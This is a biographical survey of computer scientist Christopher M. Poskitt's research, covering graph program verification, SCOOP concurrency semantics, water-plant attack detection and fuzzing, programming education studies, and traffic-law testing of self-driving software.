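# The career and research of Christopher M. Poskitt, from York to Singapore Management University

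## The doctorate at York: proving graph programs correct

Christopher M. Poskitt is a British computer scientist who works on making software correct and secure. He is an Associate Professor of Computer Science (Education) at Singapore Management University (SMU). According to his CV, he left the University of York for a research post at ETH Zurich in January 2013, moved to the Singapore University of Technology and Design in 2016, and joined SMU in January 2020. His research began with mathematical proofs about programs that rewrite graphs and moved on to water-treatment plants and self-driving cars. Since 2025 he has also worked on agents that use large language models to choose actions and software tools to carry them out.

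### Proof, testing and enforcement

Poskitt's research repeatedly uses three approaches to faulty software, and a simple example shows how they differ. Suppose a program opens and closes the valve that fills a water tank, and the tank must never overflow. Once an engineer has written that requirement down precisely, it is a specification.

In formal verification, the engineer proves mathematically that the program meets the specification. The proof covers every run that the mathematics describes, including runs nobody would have thought to try. But it takes a lot of skilled work, and it is only as good as the specification and the model of the tank.

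Testing means running the program on particular inputs and watching the water level. An overflow is firm evidence of a fault, but even a thousand runs without one don't rule out an overflow on the next input. Fuzzing is large-scale testing in which a tool generates the inputs automatically, often using earlier results to steer towards a failure.

Runtime enforcement comes later still, once the program is in service. A monitor checks what the program is about to do, and changes or blocks any action that would break the rule. This can work even if nobody has found the underlying fault, but the monitor needs a rule it can check in time and a safe alternative action.

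Poskitt's doctorate was formal verification of a fairly pure sort.

### The York years

Poskitt took a BSc at York in 2009 and stayed for a doctorate under Detlef Plump, whose research centred on a programming language called GP, for Graph Programs. The university gave Poskitt its Vice-Chancellor's Teaching Award in 2011, while he was a research student. He also spent three months in Munich with Tobias Nipkow's group, learning to use Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them.

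Poskitt's thesis, *Verification of Graph Programs*, is dated June 2013. Poskitt deposited it in the university's repository that November, but Poskitt's CV and homepage give 2014 as the year of the degree.

### What a graph program does

A graph here is a set of nodes joined by arrows, called edges, with labels on both. Graphs can represent computer networks, the pointers in a C program or the design of a whole system, so a language that works on them directly saves the programmer much low-level bookkeeping. Plump's GP 2, the version in the thesis, is such a language. Its programs consist of rules and a short command that controls them. The left side of each rule is the pattern to look for, and the right side is its replacement. The command can apply one rule from a set, run two programs in sequence, branch, or repeat a program as long as possible. Repetition is written as an exclamation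 mark.

One of the thesis's examples gives each node a number, its "colour", so that no two neighbouring nodes have the same one:

```
main = init!; inc!

init:   x            ⇒   x:0
inc:    x:i → y:i    ⇒   x:i → y:i+1
```

The rule `init` adds the colour 0 to a node with a plain label `x`. The program repeats this until no plain label remains. It then applies `inc`, which takes an edge whose two ends have the same colour and raises the colour at the arrowhead by one, until no such edge remains.

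GP 2 does not specify which matching edge `inc` picks, and this nondeterminism makes such programs hard to reason about. In a chain of three nodes, a → b → c, all coloured 0, `inc` can start with either edge. If it starts with the edge from a to b, then b becomes 1 and the program stops with the colours 0, 1, 0. If it starts with the edge from b to c, then c becomes 1 and next b becomes 1. Now b and c have the same colour, so c becomes 2, and the program stops with 0, 1, 2. In general, one input can lead to many graphs, to a failure (when a program calls a rule that matches nowhere) or to a run that never ends, and any claim about the program has to cover all of these possibilities.

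### Triples and conditions

To prove such claims, Poskitt used Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Its basic statement is the triple {P} program {Q}. For graph programs, this means that if the program starts on a graph satisfying P, the precondition, every graph it can end with satisfies Q, the postcondition. This reading is called partial correctness. It does not require the program to finish, so a program that runs forever satisfies every such triple.

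P and Q must be written in a language suited to graphs. Poskitt used what he called E-conditions, short for nested conditions with expressions. The simplest E-condition is a picture of a small graph with the claim that this graph occurs somewhere in the larger one. Pictures can be nested, so "every node has an outgoing edge" becomes "for every node x, there exists an extension of this picture in which an edge leads from x to some node y". Conditions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and side conditions such as y > x restrict the labels.

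Annegret Habel, Karl-Heinz Pennemann and Arend Rensink had already developed nested conditions, but without expressions in the labels. *Hoare-Style Verification of Graph Programs* (Poskitt and Plump, 2012) shows why expressions matter, using the property that some node has an integer label. The older conditions would need an infinite list of cases (a node labelled 0, or 1, or −1, and so on), while an E-condition needs only one variable, constrained to be an integer.

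The remaining ingredient is a set of proof rules, one for each construct of the language, so that the proof of a large program is built from proofs about its parts:

- For a single rewriting rule, a construction called Pre starts from the desired postcondition and works backwards. It considers every way in which the postcondition could overlap with what the rule has just written, carries the result back to the rule's left side, and requires it of every place where the rule could apply.
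- For a sequence A; B, it is enough to find a midpoint M and prove {P} A {M} and {M} B {Q}.
- For a branch, one proves the first arm assuming that the test rule applies, and the second assuming that it does not.
- For a loop, one finds an invariant, a condition that each round preserves. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds, and the rule in the loop no longer applies anywhere.
- A precondition may always give way to a stronger one and a postcondition to a weaker one, provided somebody proves the implication.

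### The colouring program, step by step

Poskitt proves that if every node starts with a plain label, any graph the program outputs has a proper colouring, with natural numbers as the colours. His proof uses three conditions, called here Plain (every node has a plain label), Mixed (every node has either a plain label or a label with a colour) and Coloured (every node has a label with a colour).

`init` turns one plain node into a node with colour 0 and leaves the others alone, so if Mixed held before, it holds afterwards. Because Mixed is an invariant, the loop rule gives {Mixed} init! {Mixed, and no plain node is left}. Plain implies Mixed, because a graph with only plain nodes is a special case of a mixed graph, and a mixed graph with no plain nodes is a coloured one. It follows that {Plain} init! {Coloured} holds.

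`inc` replaces a natural number i with i+1, which is also a natural number, so Coloured is an invariant. The loop rule therefore gives {Coloured} inc! {Coloured, and `inc` applies nowhere}. Since `inc` applies wherever two neighbours share a colour, if it applies nowhere, no neighbours share a colour and the colouring is proper. The sequence rule joins the two halves with Coloured as the midpoint, which completes the proof.

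Most of the work in this neat proof is choosing the invariants. The part of the postcondition that a user cares about follows almost immediately from the fact that the second loop has stopped.

Poskitt and Plump's 2012 workshop paper, *Verifying Total Correctness of Graph Programs*, covers how to prove that a program stops. Its results went into the thesis. The paper adds two stronger readings of the triple. Weak total correctness also rules out runs that get stuck or never end, and total correctness rules out failure as well. For each loop, the prover must now supply a function from graphs to natural numbers whose value decreases with every round. This value cannot decrease forever, so the loop must end.

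For `init` the number of plain nodes will do. For `inc` the function is less obvious, because the colours go up. Poskitt first strengthens the invariant: whenever some node has a colour c above 0, another node has the colour c−1. The colours in use therefore run from 0 without gaps, and in a graph of n nodes they cannot add up to more than 0 + 1 + … + (n−1). The function he chose is

(0 + 1 + … + n) − (the sum of all colours),

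and each use of `inc` lowers it by exactly one. On the three-node chain it begins at 6. The short run ends at 5 and the longer one at 3.

### What the thesis established

A proof system is sound if it can prove only true triples. Poskitt proved soundness for all three readings by checking each proof rule against the formal definition of GP 2.

Completeness, the converse, is harder to achieve. No system can prove every true triple once its conditions include ordinary arithmetic, because by Gödel's theorem no system proves every true statement of arithmetic. Logicians therefore settle for relative completeness, which means that every true triple has a proof if one may consult an oracle about implications between conditions. Poskitt proved this for partial correctness, assuming that the language of conditions can express the weakest precondition of any program. He also proved that a suitable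 decreasing function exists for every loop that terminates. The function is the length of the longest run still possible, though knowing that it exists is little help in finding it.

E-conditions do not meet the assumption about richness. For instance, they cannot express that a graph has an even number of nodes, and some loops have a weakest precondition of that kind. This does not prove that the system is incomplete with E-conditions, because a triple they cannot express is not a counterexample. The thesis leaves open whether the system is relatively complete with them.

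Poskitt also deliberately allowed only sets of rules, not whole programs, as the tests of branches and the bodies of loops. The proof rules for branches and loops need a condition meaning "this program can succeed from here". He showed that if such conditions were available for every program, no general procedure could check whether a given graph satisfies a given condition, because that procedure would also solve the halting problem. The restriction keeps the check decidable, and the inconvenience to programmers is slight. They have to mark nodes outside a test, rather than inside it where GP 2 would discard the marks, and clean up afterwards.

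Poskitt's choice of Hoare logic was debatable. Habel, Pennemann and Rensink had followed Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of program proof, and computed the weakest precondition of an entire program, which left a theorem prover with a single implication to check. That approach promises more automation, but for programs with loops the computed condition is infinitely long, and if the prover fails, a person has to work through one large, opaque formula. Poskitt's system needs human ideas from the start, but only in particular places, chiefly the invariants. Both approaches still depend on implications between conditions, which no algorithm can decide in general. In his thesis, Poskitt argued for these implications by hand.

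Poskitt acknowledges the limits of the work in his thesis. Its examples are small, and its theorems had not been checked with a proof assistant. The system also has no way to relate the output graph to the input. A program that deleted the whole graph would therefore also meet the specification in the colouring proof, because an empty graph has no adjacent nodes with the same colour.

The most serious gap is that E-conditions describe local patterns, so they cannot express properties of a whole graph, such as that it is connected or that a path of unspecified length joins two nodes. One of the example programs checks whether a path leads from one marked node to another and adds an edge if none does. Poskitt could prove that the program always finishes and leaves the labels in order, but not that the path exists at the end, which the program is meant to ensure.

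### Whole-graph properties, and proofs that bugs exist

In 2014 Poskitt and Plump addressed this gap in *Verifying Monadic Second-Order Properties of Graph Programs*. Monadic second-order logic allows statements about sets of nodes or edges as well as single ones, so it can express that a graph is connected, meaning that however the nodes are divided into two non-empty sets, some edge runs between them. At ETH Zurich, Poskitt also used graph rewriting to model the concurrency system SCOOP.

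His next papers on graph programs themselves, *Incorrectness Logic for Graph Programs* (2021) and, with Plump, *Monadic Second-Order Incorrectness Logic for GP 2* (2023), present logics for proving that a program can go wrong, rather than that it is correct. An incorrectness triple, [P] program [Q], means that every graph satisfying Q is the result of some run from a graph satisfying P. It may leave out possible results but must not include impossible ones, whereas a Hoare triple may include impossible results but must not leave out any possible ones.

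For the colouring program, "From plain labels, the result has a proper colouring" is true as a Hoare triple but false as an incorrectness triple, because some proper colourings are unreachable. For example, if a graph has two nodes joined by a single edge, colouring the tail 1 and the head 0 is proper, but no run produces it because `inc` only raises the colour at the head.

A true incorrectness triple for the same program is that the plain chain a → b → c can end with the colours 0, 1, 2. Suppose the specification had allowed at most two colours on a chain. Somebody trying to prove this in Hoare logic would get stuck, and could not tell from that alone whether the program was wrong or the invariant badly chosen. The incorrectness triple shows that the program is wrong, because it can produce a third colour. As in testing, a failure found this way is real, but a single triple can cover infinitely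 many graphs.

The last research paper on graph programs listed on Poskitt's CV is from 2023. By then, most of his publications were about industrial plants, vehicles and teaching programming.

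## Research posts at ETH Zurich and SUTD, 2013 to 2020

From January 2013 to January 2016, Poskitt was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, where he worked with Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel programming language. Eiffel programmers write contracts into their code. These contracts consist of preconditions and postconditions like those of a Hoare triple, but the computer can also evaluate them while the program runs. Poskitt already knew these ideas, but the programs were now ordinary object-oriented software.

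### SCOOP and the dining philosophers

SCOOP is a way of writing concurrent programs, in which several threads of control run at once. Meyer proposed its basic ideas in the 1990s, and its main implementation is for Eiffel. Concurrent programs are hard to get right because one thread may read data while another is changing it. SCOOP therefore gives every object a handler, the only thread that may call the object's routines. Other handlers must send it requests. The sender waits for the answer to a query, but carries on at once after sending a command, which returns no result.

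Programmers put these requests inside a "separate block", which names the objects it uses. SCOOP guarantees that the handlers of those objects receive the block's requests in the order written, with no requests from other handlers in between. If one handler colours two objects green while another colours them both indigo, an observer will see two green objects or two indigo ones, but never one of each.

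The implementers of SCOOP changed how they provide this guarantee. In the older execution model, Request Queues, each handler had a single queue with a lock. A sender took the locks for all the objects in its block and held them until the block ended, while other senders waited. The newer model, Queues of Queues, gives each sender a private queue. Several senders can add requests at the same time, and the receiving handler works through the private queues one by one. The guarantee still holds, and senders wait much less.

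Corrodi, Heußner and Poskitt (2017), in *A semantics comparison workbench for a concurrent, asynchronous, distributed programming language*, examined whether existing programs behave the same way under the two models. Claudio Corrodi had written his dissertation at ETH under Poskitt's supervision, and Alexander Heußner worked at the University of Bamberg. Their method was close to the subject of Poskitt's doctorate. A graph represents the program's state, including its handlers, objects and waiting requests, and graph-rewriting rules represent the steps of execution. Heußner, Poskitt and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Practical Graph-Based Verification for an Object-Oriented Concurrency Model*, had started with one set of rules for the features that the known versions of SCOOP share. *A Graph-Based Semantics Workbench for Concurrent Asynchronous Programs* (2016) made the rules for queues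 and locks exchangeable, so that the same program could run under either model. GROOVE, a general tool for graph rewriting, then explored every state the program could reach.

The discrepancy was found in the dining philosophers problem, a classic exercise. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the left fork and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats, which is a deadlock. SCOOP's official documentation gives a solution in which a philosopher names both forks in one `separate` block and eats inside it. This works under the older model because entering the block locks both forks together. A "lazy" variant, which takes the forks one after the other, can deadlock.

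Neither program deadlocks under the newer model. Corrodi and colleagues had also written a rule that matches whenever two neighbours are inside their separate blocks at the same time. For the official solution, this rule never matched under the older model but did under the newer one. The philosophers sent their forks only commands, so they never had to wait, and two neighbours could "eat" with the same fork. This didn't break SCOOP's guarantee, but programmers had come to think of a separate block as a lock, and the official example relied on that. Replacing the commands with queries fixes the program, because queries force the philosophers to wait.

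Exploring every state is practical only for small programs. With three philosophers, the official solution had 99,198 states under the older model and 227,797 under the newer one, and the searches took about 7 and 25 minutes on a laptop. The team also could not prove that their rules matched the real implementations, which had no complete formal description. They stepped through simulations with the people who had designed and programmed SCOOP, and compared the results with the behaviour of the real compiler.

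### Making contracts easier to use

AutoProof, another ETH tool, tries to prove that Eiffel code satisfies its contracts. It runs unattended, but the programmer must first supply loop invariants and other hints. *The AutoProof Verifier* (Furia, Poskitt and Tschannen, 2015) describes how people other than its developers used it. Nine groups of students on a graduate course had to write two sorting algorithms and prove that the output was sorted and contained exactly the elements of the input. Six groups succeeded with quick sort and five with bucket sort, including three groups that relied on a lemma they could not prove.

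Three groups wrote self-contradictory specifications. If no state satisfies a precondition, any claim about the result is trivially true, so AutoProof reported success. Experts grow suspicious when a difficult proof succeeds very quickly, but students may take it for progress.

Furia and colleagues also tried the tool themselves on code from an introductory programming course that was not written with verification in mind. They verified every routine in two simple board games, but only 78% of those in a library for modelling public transport. To verify that much of the library, they had to expand its annotations from 442 lines to 1,077.

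Checking contracts while a program runs needs no proof, but it is slow on large amounts of data, and programmers often switch it off after debugging. In *Contract-Based General-Purpose GPU Programming*, Kolesnichenko, Poskitt and colleagues (2014) moved the checks to the graphics processor, which can apply one operation to many items at once. Their library, SafeGPU, let Eiffel programmers use the processor without writing low-level code. It was about as fast as handwritten code on most of the six benchmarks. Contract checking slowed SafeGPU programs by a factor of at most 1.14, while full checking slowed ordinary Eiffel programs about sevenfold on average for inputs of a million elements.

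### SUTD and its water plant

Poskitt joined the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) as a research fellow in March 2016, and was a lecturer and research fellow there from January 2018 to January 2020. His main collaborators were Jun Sun, a faculty member, and Yuqi Chen, a doctoral student whose 2019 thesis Poskitt co-supervised. According to Sun's FM 2026 conference biography, he received his doctorate from the National University of Singapore in 2006 and co-founded PAT, a model checker (a program that searches a system's possible states for errors). Poskitt's CV does not name a supervisor for the fellowship, but his papers with Sun and Chen began in its first year. The collaboration continued after the fellowship ended. Sun moved to SMU in 2019, and he and Poskitt are the faculty members of the System Analysis and Verification (SAV) Group there. Chen is a former research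 fellow of the group.

For this work, SUTD had Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down but fully working water purification plant for security research that can produce five gallons of drinking water a minute. The water passes through six stages, each with its own programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and sends commands to valves and pumps. The plant has 42 sensors and actuators, and a database called the historian records their readings and signals.

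The PLC programs have no loops and are essentially large nested if-statements, so they are easy to analyse one at a time. A proof about one program would show which command it sends for a given reading, but how the water then behaves depends on the physics of the plant and the other five controllers. An attacker inside the network can also falsify a reading, causing a correct program to send the wrong command.

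Single readings don't help much in spotting this. For example, a nearly full tank is worrying if it is still filling but not if it is draining. A monitor therefore needs a model of how the whole plant should behave over time. Nobody knew the exact equations for SWaT, and even specialists find it extremely hard to write an accurate model of such a plant by hand.

### Learning from mutants

Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2016), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation*, proposed learning the model from examples. A learning algorithm can find the border between normal and abnormal behaviour more easily with examples of both, so the team produced abnormal ones by making small changes to the controllers' code. They took the idea from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small errors in a program to see whether their tests catch them. An attacker trying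 to avoid notice might also make only small changes.

The first trial was manual. In *Learning from Mutants*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) automated the procedure on a SWaT simulator that uses the plant's control code and models water flow but not the chemistry.

They first recorded normal behaviour by running the simulator for 30 minutes from each of 20 combinations of tank levels, some with tanks full or empty, and logging the levels of five tanks every 5 milliseconds.

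Next, a script produced 700 mutants, copies of the simulator each with one random change in one PLC program. The change might replace > with ≥, "and" with "or", or one constant with another. The mutants ran from the same starting points, and only 91 behaved differently from the original.

Even those 91 behaved normally some of the time, because a PLC might not reach the altered line for a while. Labelling all their data as abnormal would have misled the learning algorithm, so the team filtered it first. Each item of data paired the five tank levels at one moment with the levels 250 milliseconds later. For every pair from a mutant, they set the original simulator to the earlier levels and ran it for 250 milliseconds. If the simulator reached the same later levels, they discarded the pair. Otherwise, they kept it as an example of abnormal behaviour.

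This left 1.68 million pairs, about half of them normal. The team used 70% to train a support vector machine, an algorithm that fits a boundary between two classes, and kept the rest for testing. A simple linear boundary classified 63% of the test pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A much more flexible boundary raised this to 91%, with 99.3% of the normal pairs classified correctly but only 82.8% of the abnormal ones. With 300 mutants instead of 700, accuracy fell to 63%.

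Chen and colleagues call the learned boundary an invariant, but it rests on statistical evidence rather than proof, unlike the loop invariants in Poskitt's thesis. They sampled normal runs from five new starting points, and each time a standard test supported the claim that the classifier labels at least 91% of normal data correctly. They note that a classifier that labelled everything normal would also pass this test, so they still had to check whether theirs could detect attacks.

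They tried 55 attacks on the simulator. Fifteen came from a benchmark of 36 attacks that researchers had carried out on the real plant, and involved false sensor readings or false commands on the network. The classifier detected all 15, two of them late. In those two, the false reading drifted by a millimetre a second and had no physical effect until it reached the point at which a PLC operates a valve or pump. The other 40 attacks were new mutants, chosen because they affected the plant. The classifier detected 32 and missed eight whose effects were too close to normal behaviour. Altogether it detected 47 of the 55 attacks, or 85%.

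The test conditions favoured the classifier. The 40 code changes came from the same random process as the training data, whereas a real intruder would choose changes carefully. The team also assumed that the historian recorded the true water level even when an attacker was sending a PLC a false one. They counted an attack as detected when the classifier labelled more than 85% of the subsequent pairs abnormal. A working monitor would need a similar rule, because the classifier also mislabels about one normal pair in 140.

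It was also unclear whether the mutants justified the extra effort. In 2017 Poskitt, Chen and Sun, with Jun Inoue and Yoriyuki Yamagata, had used unsupervised learning to detect anomalies in SWaT, which needs no labelled examples of abnormal behaviour. Chen and colleagues expected the mutants to make their detector more sensitive, but had not yet compared the two methods on the same data.

The group soon had a more direct method for detecting altered code. Poskitt (2023), in *Research Statement*, describes a 2021 system, again developed with Chen and Sun, that uses neural networks to predict how a PLC's program should respond to its inputs. A mismatch suggests that somebody has tampered with the program. He reports nearly 100% accuracy on code changes that had an effect.

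### Fuzzing the plant

The 2018 experiment used random code changes because no benchmark of such attacks existed for SWaT, and the simulator could reproduce fewer than half of the network attacks. According to Poskitt, the team kept running into this shortage of test cases. They turned to fuzzing to generate their own attacks and test defences before a real intruder did.

Fuzzing a plant blindly would be slow, because water takes time to move and most random settings of the valves and pumps do no harm. In their 2019 method, Chen, Poskitt, Sun and two colleagues trained a model on the plant's logs to predict how the sensor readings would respond to a given setting. A search algorithm then used the predictions to look for settings that would push the plant towards an unsafe state. Their 2020 version changed individual bits in the network messages. It needed less training data because it used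 active learning, in which the algorithm picks the trials expected to improve the model most.

This work produced tests for SWaT that covered 27 unsafe states, six of which were missing from an existing benchmark that experts on the plant had compiled by hand.

A fuzzer can also produce hundreds of tests that are effectively the same. For example, two tests might make a tank overflow by opening the same valve, with the second also switching on an unrelated pump. An engineer learns nothing new from the second test. In 2023 Poskitt, Chen, Sun and Yu Jiang published a method that finds the smallest set of events responsible for an unsafe state, then steers the search towards states with different causes. Poskitt (2025) reports in *Research Statement* that the method substantially improved coverage on a real water-treatment system.

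### Detectors that know too little

By 2023, in a case study of SWaT with Rajib Ranjan Maiti and others, Poskitt had also found that an attacker who knew the plant's design could exploit detectors that learn only from past data, for example by using backup pumps. A backup pump may rarely run in normal operation, so the logs may contain little from which a detector could learn how it should behave.

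Poskitt and his colleagues proposed adding rules taken from the plant's design documents. One such rule might be that the backup pump runs only when the main pump has stopped, which holds even if the main pump has never failed. However, somebody may have to read the documents and write the rules, which is the kind of work the 2018 method was meant to avoid.

Another project from 2023 was closer to Poskitt's early research. He worked with Kun Wang and others to develop K-ST, a formal definition of Structured Text, a language for programming PLCs. The definition is executable, so engineers can check a compiler's output against it. The team found previously unknown compiler defects this way.

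Evo-Defender (2025), the most recent of these systems, combines the fuzzing with the learned detectors. Qingyuan Hu, Poskitt, Sun and Chen set a guided fuzzer, which looks for increasingly subtle and varied attacks, against an anomaly detector that learns from those attacks incrementally. As the detector improves, the fuzzer has to find new attacks. The 2018 detector learned only once, from a fixed set of mutants. Poskitt describes the gain in detection on realistic testbeds as significant, but gives no figures in his statement.

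Such a detector can learn only from attacks that the fuzzer can produce, but real attacks may unfold in several stages and cross from the computer network into the physical plant. In a 2025 review of security models for cyber-physical systems, Shaofei Huang, Poskitt and Lwin Khin Shar found fundamental gaps in how existing methods represent such attacks.

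## Singapore Management University: teaching and self-driving cars, from 2020

Poskitt joined Singapore Management University (SMU) in January 2020 as an assistant professor of information systems (education). According to his CV, he became an assistant professor of computer science (education) in April 2021 and an associate professor in July 2023. At many universities, "education" in a title like this marks a career path weighted towards teaching. SMU's *Faculty Profile* lists him as supervisor of his school's undergraduate instructors. Most of the publications on his CV nevertheless date from after he joined SMU.

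Poskitt's main administrative role, since January 2023, is Director of Undergraduate Administration in the School of Computing and Information Systems. He also directed a major in smart-city management and technology from January 2022 to June 2025. He coordinates Software Project Management and a second course, which he lists as IT Solution Lifecycle Management in 2025–26 and DevOps Principles and Practices in 2026–27. He has also taught Enterprise Solution Development and a course on digital business. SMU gave him its Most Promising Teacher Award in 2023. He received a Distinguished Reviewer Award from the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), for which he helped select papers.

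### Students and their own faulty code

Computing students can graduate knowing little about security, because many universities teach it only in optional courses. Shar, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) tried adding some security teaching to SMU's compulsory second-year web programming course, as they describe in *XSS for the Masses*. XSS, or cross-site scripting, is an attack that makes a website run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. Students often used a convenient JavaScript property, `innerHTML`, to put content on a page, and many didn't know that it can let an attacker's code run if the program doesn't check the content first.

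The course was already full and most of its instructors weren't security specialists, so the team added one two-hour online lecture in the mid-term break. The lecturer demonstrated common weaknesses by running ZAP, a tool that automatically attacks a website and lists the vulnerabilities it finds. Students could then earn up to 2 bonus marks out of 25 for securing their group projects.

To measure the effect, Shar and colleagues ran ZAP on 87 projects from the previous two runs of the course and 92 from the year of the lecture. The median number of vulnerabilities per project fell from 56 to 51.5. The mean rose from 73 to 94 because of one project with 2,569 vulnerabilities. Without that project, the mean was 67. High-risk vulnerabilities made up about 0.5% of the total before and after.

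The median was only 34 in the 15 projects whose teams had declared a particular effort on security, but these teams were self-selected and may have been keener from the start. Poskitt later described the outcome as "notably fewer flaws", which fits those 15 projects better than the year as a whole. In focus groups and a survey, students said that the lecture had raised their awareness, that the marks mattered, and that the material should come earlier.

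A later study concerned refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Lecturers usually give students a program to tidy up that contains "smells", which are signs that code needs refactoring, such as the same lines copied into several places. At SMU, some students struggled to understand the program, and students tended to treat the task as an isolated exercise that gave them little confidence with their own code.

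In *Fixing Your Own Smells*, Tan and Poskitt (2024) therefore had students complete a programming exercise designed to lead them into writing particular code smells, then refactor the result. They examined whether this first step helped students complete the refactoring, which method they preferred and how confident they felt about spotting smells in future. Poskitt reports that it improved students' familiarity with the code, their confidence and their use of refactoring in their own work, but he gives no figures in his summary.

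In *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, Kurniawan, Chandra, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) also had students work on their own mistakes, this time with help from a language model. Their tool, CodeHinter, highlights suspicious lines in a student's program and offers hints and quizzes to guide them towards a correction. An earlier version used breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen line. The team replaced these with print statements, which they expected beginners to find simpler. Participants in the pilot tried both versions.

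### Traffic laws as tests

For his research on self-driving cars, Poskitt returned to fuzzing, which he had used on the water plant. He worked with Jun Sun, his collaborator since SUTD, and Yang Sun, a doctoral student at SMU. With others, they built four systems between 2022 and 2025. Poskitt presents them as one line of work that finds out when driving software breaks the law, prevents it from doing so, explains accidents and repairs the way the car drives. The main experiments all ran in simulators and used Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

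Apollo consists of modules that pass messages to one another. The perception module detects what is around the car. The planning software predicts what other road users will do and plots a path, with a position and speed for each of the next few moments. The control module turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Researchers had mostly tested such software by checking whether the simulated car crashed or reached its destination. A car could pass both tests while jumping every red light. Yang Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, used China's road traffic regulations as the test instead. They wrote the rules in a language based on signal temporal logic (STL), which can state that something must always hold, must hold at some point within a given time, or must hold until something else happens. Part of the red-light rule in Article 38, for example, becomes:

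```
always:  if    the light ahead is red
         and   the stop line or junction is within 2 m
         and   the car is not turning right
         then  its speed drops below 0.5 within 3 time steps
```

Article 38 doesn't specify the 2 metres or the three time steps. The team chose these numbers because a computer needs such values to check the rule, and users can change them. The team also wrote the rules in a driver's terms, such as "the light ahead", rather than coordinates on a particular map, so the same rule works at any junction. The team could express 57 of the 60 relevant rules. The other three, including a duty to obey ferry staff, were too vague. Only 24 were testable, because the simulator lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights.

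LawBreaker guides its search for violations by scoring how close each drive came to breaking the law, which a simple pass or fail would not show. For a speed limit of 80 km/h, the score is the car's top speed in km/h minus 80. A drive that peaks at 60 scores −20, one that peaks at 78 scores −2 and one that peaks at 85 scores 5. A score of zero or more means a violation. When a law has two conditions, the score is the lower of their scores if a violation requires both, and the higher if either is enough.

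Some rules can be broken in more than one way. At a yellow light, a car can break the law by hesitating when it has already reached the stop line, or by driving through when it had room to stop. LawBreaker lists the ways to break the tested rules, 82 in all, and searches for each one. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with random traffic scenarios, keeps the highest-scoring ones, then combines them and changes details such as positions, speeds and the weather.

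Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules. It rushed yellow lights and drove too fast in heavy rain and fog. In one scenario it missed a lane change and kept driving in a loop, never reaching its destination. It both broke the law and had an accident in 173 tests, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with the newer 6.0. Yang Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to 6.0's use of deep learning, which made it drive more aggressively.

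The guided search found more of the 82 possible violations than purely random scenarios did in all six comparisons, but only by an average of 0.75 to 4.75 violations. One of the 14 broken rules also requires fog lights and hazard lights in fog, and Apollo had no interface for switching them on.

The team gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects because its perception module was still under development. The results therefore concern Apollo's decisions, not its ability to recognise what is on the road. The team reproduced each violation at least three times, but could not rule out that delays between the simulator and Apollo had caused some of them.

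### Correcting the planned path

*REDriver* (Yang Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) used the same formal laws for runtime enforcement. Earlier enforcement systems for cars tended to have only blunt responses, such as emergency braking. REDriver sits between Apollo's planning and control modules, checks each planned path against the law and adjusts it if a violation looks likely. Its score is the margin left before a violation, so unlike in LawBreaker, a high score is good and zero or less means the car breaks the law.

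In the team's worked example, a car approaches a junction while the light changes:

| Time (seconds) | Light | Distance to stop line (metres) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | 44 | 42 |
| 2 | yellow | 30.66 | 28.66 |
| 4 | yellow | 19.17 | 17.17 |
| 6 | yellow | 8.15 | 6.15 |
| 8 | red | −0.75 | 0 |

The red-light rule applies only within 2 metres of the stop line or junction, so until the car is that close, the margin is its distance minus 2. At eight seconds the light is red, and the car is 0.75 metres past the line and still moving. The margin is then 0 because a condition such as "the light is red" scores 0 when it is true.

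Suppose the user wants a margin of at least 10. The path first falls short at six seconds, where the margin is 6.15. REDriver then calculates a gradient for each quantity, which shows how much the margin would change if that quantity changed slightly. Speed has almost no effect at this point, but the distances to the stop line and the junction each have a gradient of 0.5. REDriver divides the shortfall of 3.85 by 0.5 and moves the planned position back by 7.7 metres.

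Because the line and the junction are in the same place, the move increases both distances, and the margin rises by the full 7.7, to 13.85. The correction is bigger than necessary. If a correction reduced the margin, REDriver would keep halving the correction until the margin improved. REDriver does not change the rest of the path because Apollo continually makes new plans.

The team replayed LawBreaker's scenarios, running each 100 times because the simulator's behaviour varies. With a required margin of 0.7, Apollo 7.0 obeyed Article 38 in 99 runs instead of 40 at one junction, and in 95 instead of 18 at another. At both junctions, the original software had often been too hesitant at a green light. At a T-junction with heavy traffic, the number of compliant runs rose only from 45 to 50, because Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command, which overrides the planned path.

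Requiring a larger margin could make the results worse. With a required margin of 1.0, successful runs at the second junction fell from 95 to 35, because REDriver changed many paths that had been fine. A user would have to choose the margin before knowing which junctions the car will meet. The checks took under 2.5 milliseconds on average, and the average correction moved the path by less than a metre.

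REDriver could enforce seven of the 14 rules that Apollo had broken, where enforcing a rule means that Apollo then complied with it in more than half of the runs. Yang Sun and colleagues blame the other seven on missing simulator support, such as the simulated car's lack of working fog lights. They also assume accurate sensor data, so REDriver offers no protection if Apollo fails to detect a pedestrian. Because REDriver has no physical model of the car, it can change a planned position without adjusting the speed to match.

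### Explaining accidents and rewriting the driving rules

After a crash in a simulator, an engineer still has to work out what caused it, often from a long recording. In *ACAV* (2024), Huijia Sun, Poskitt and colleagues automated much of this work. Their system first discards stretches of the recording in which the car is away from junctions and other road users. This removed 62% of the recorded frames and kept 94% of the safety-critical ones.

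ACAV then uses the recording to compare Apollo's predictions with where every vehicle actually went. It checks whether Apollo classed the other vehicle as unimportant or predicted its path wrongly. If it did neither, ACAV looks for a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction, then for an unsafe speed, and finally for a failure to follow the plan, as when the car skids.

One accident happened because Apollo wrongly predicted another vehicle's path and overtook a car at a junction. It later predicted the path correctly and rightly decided to give way, but by then it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres away.

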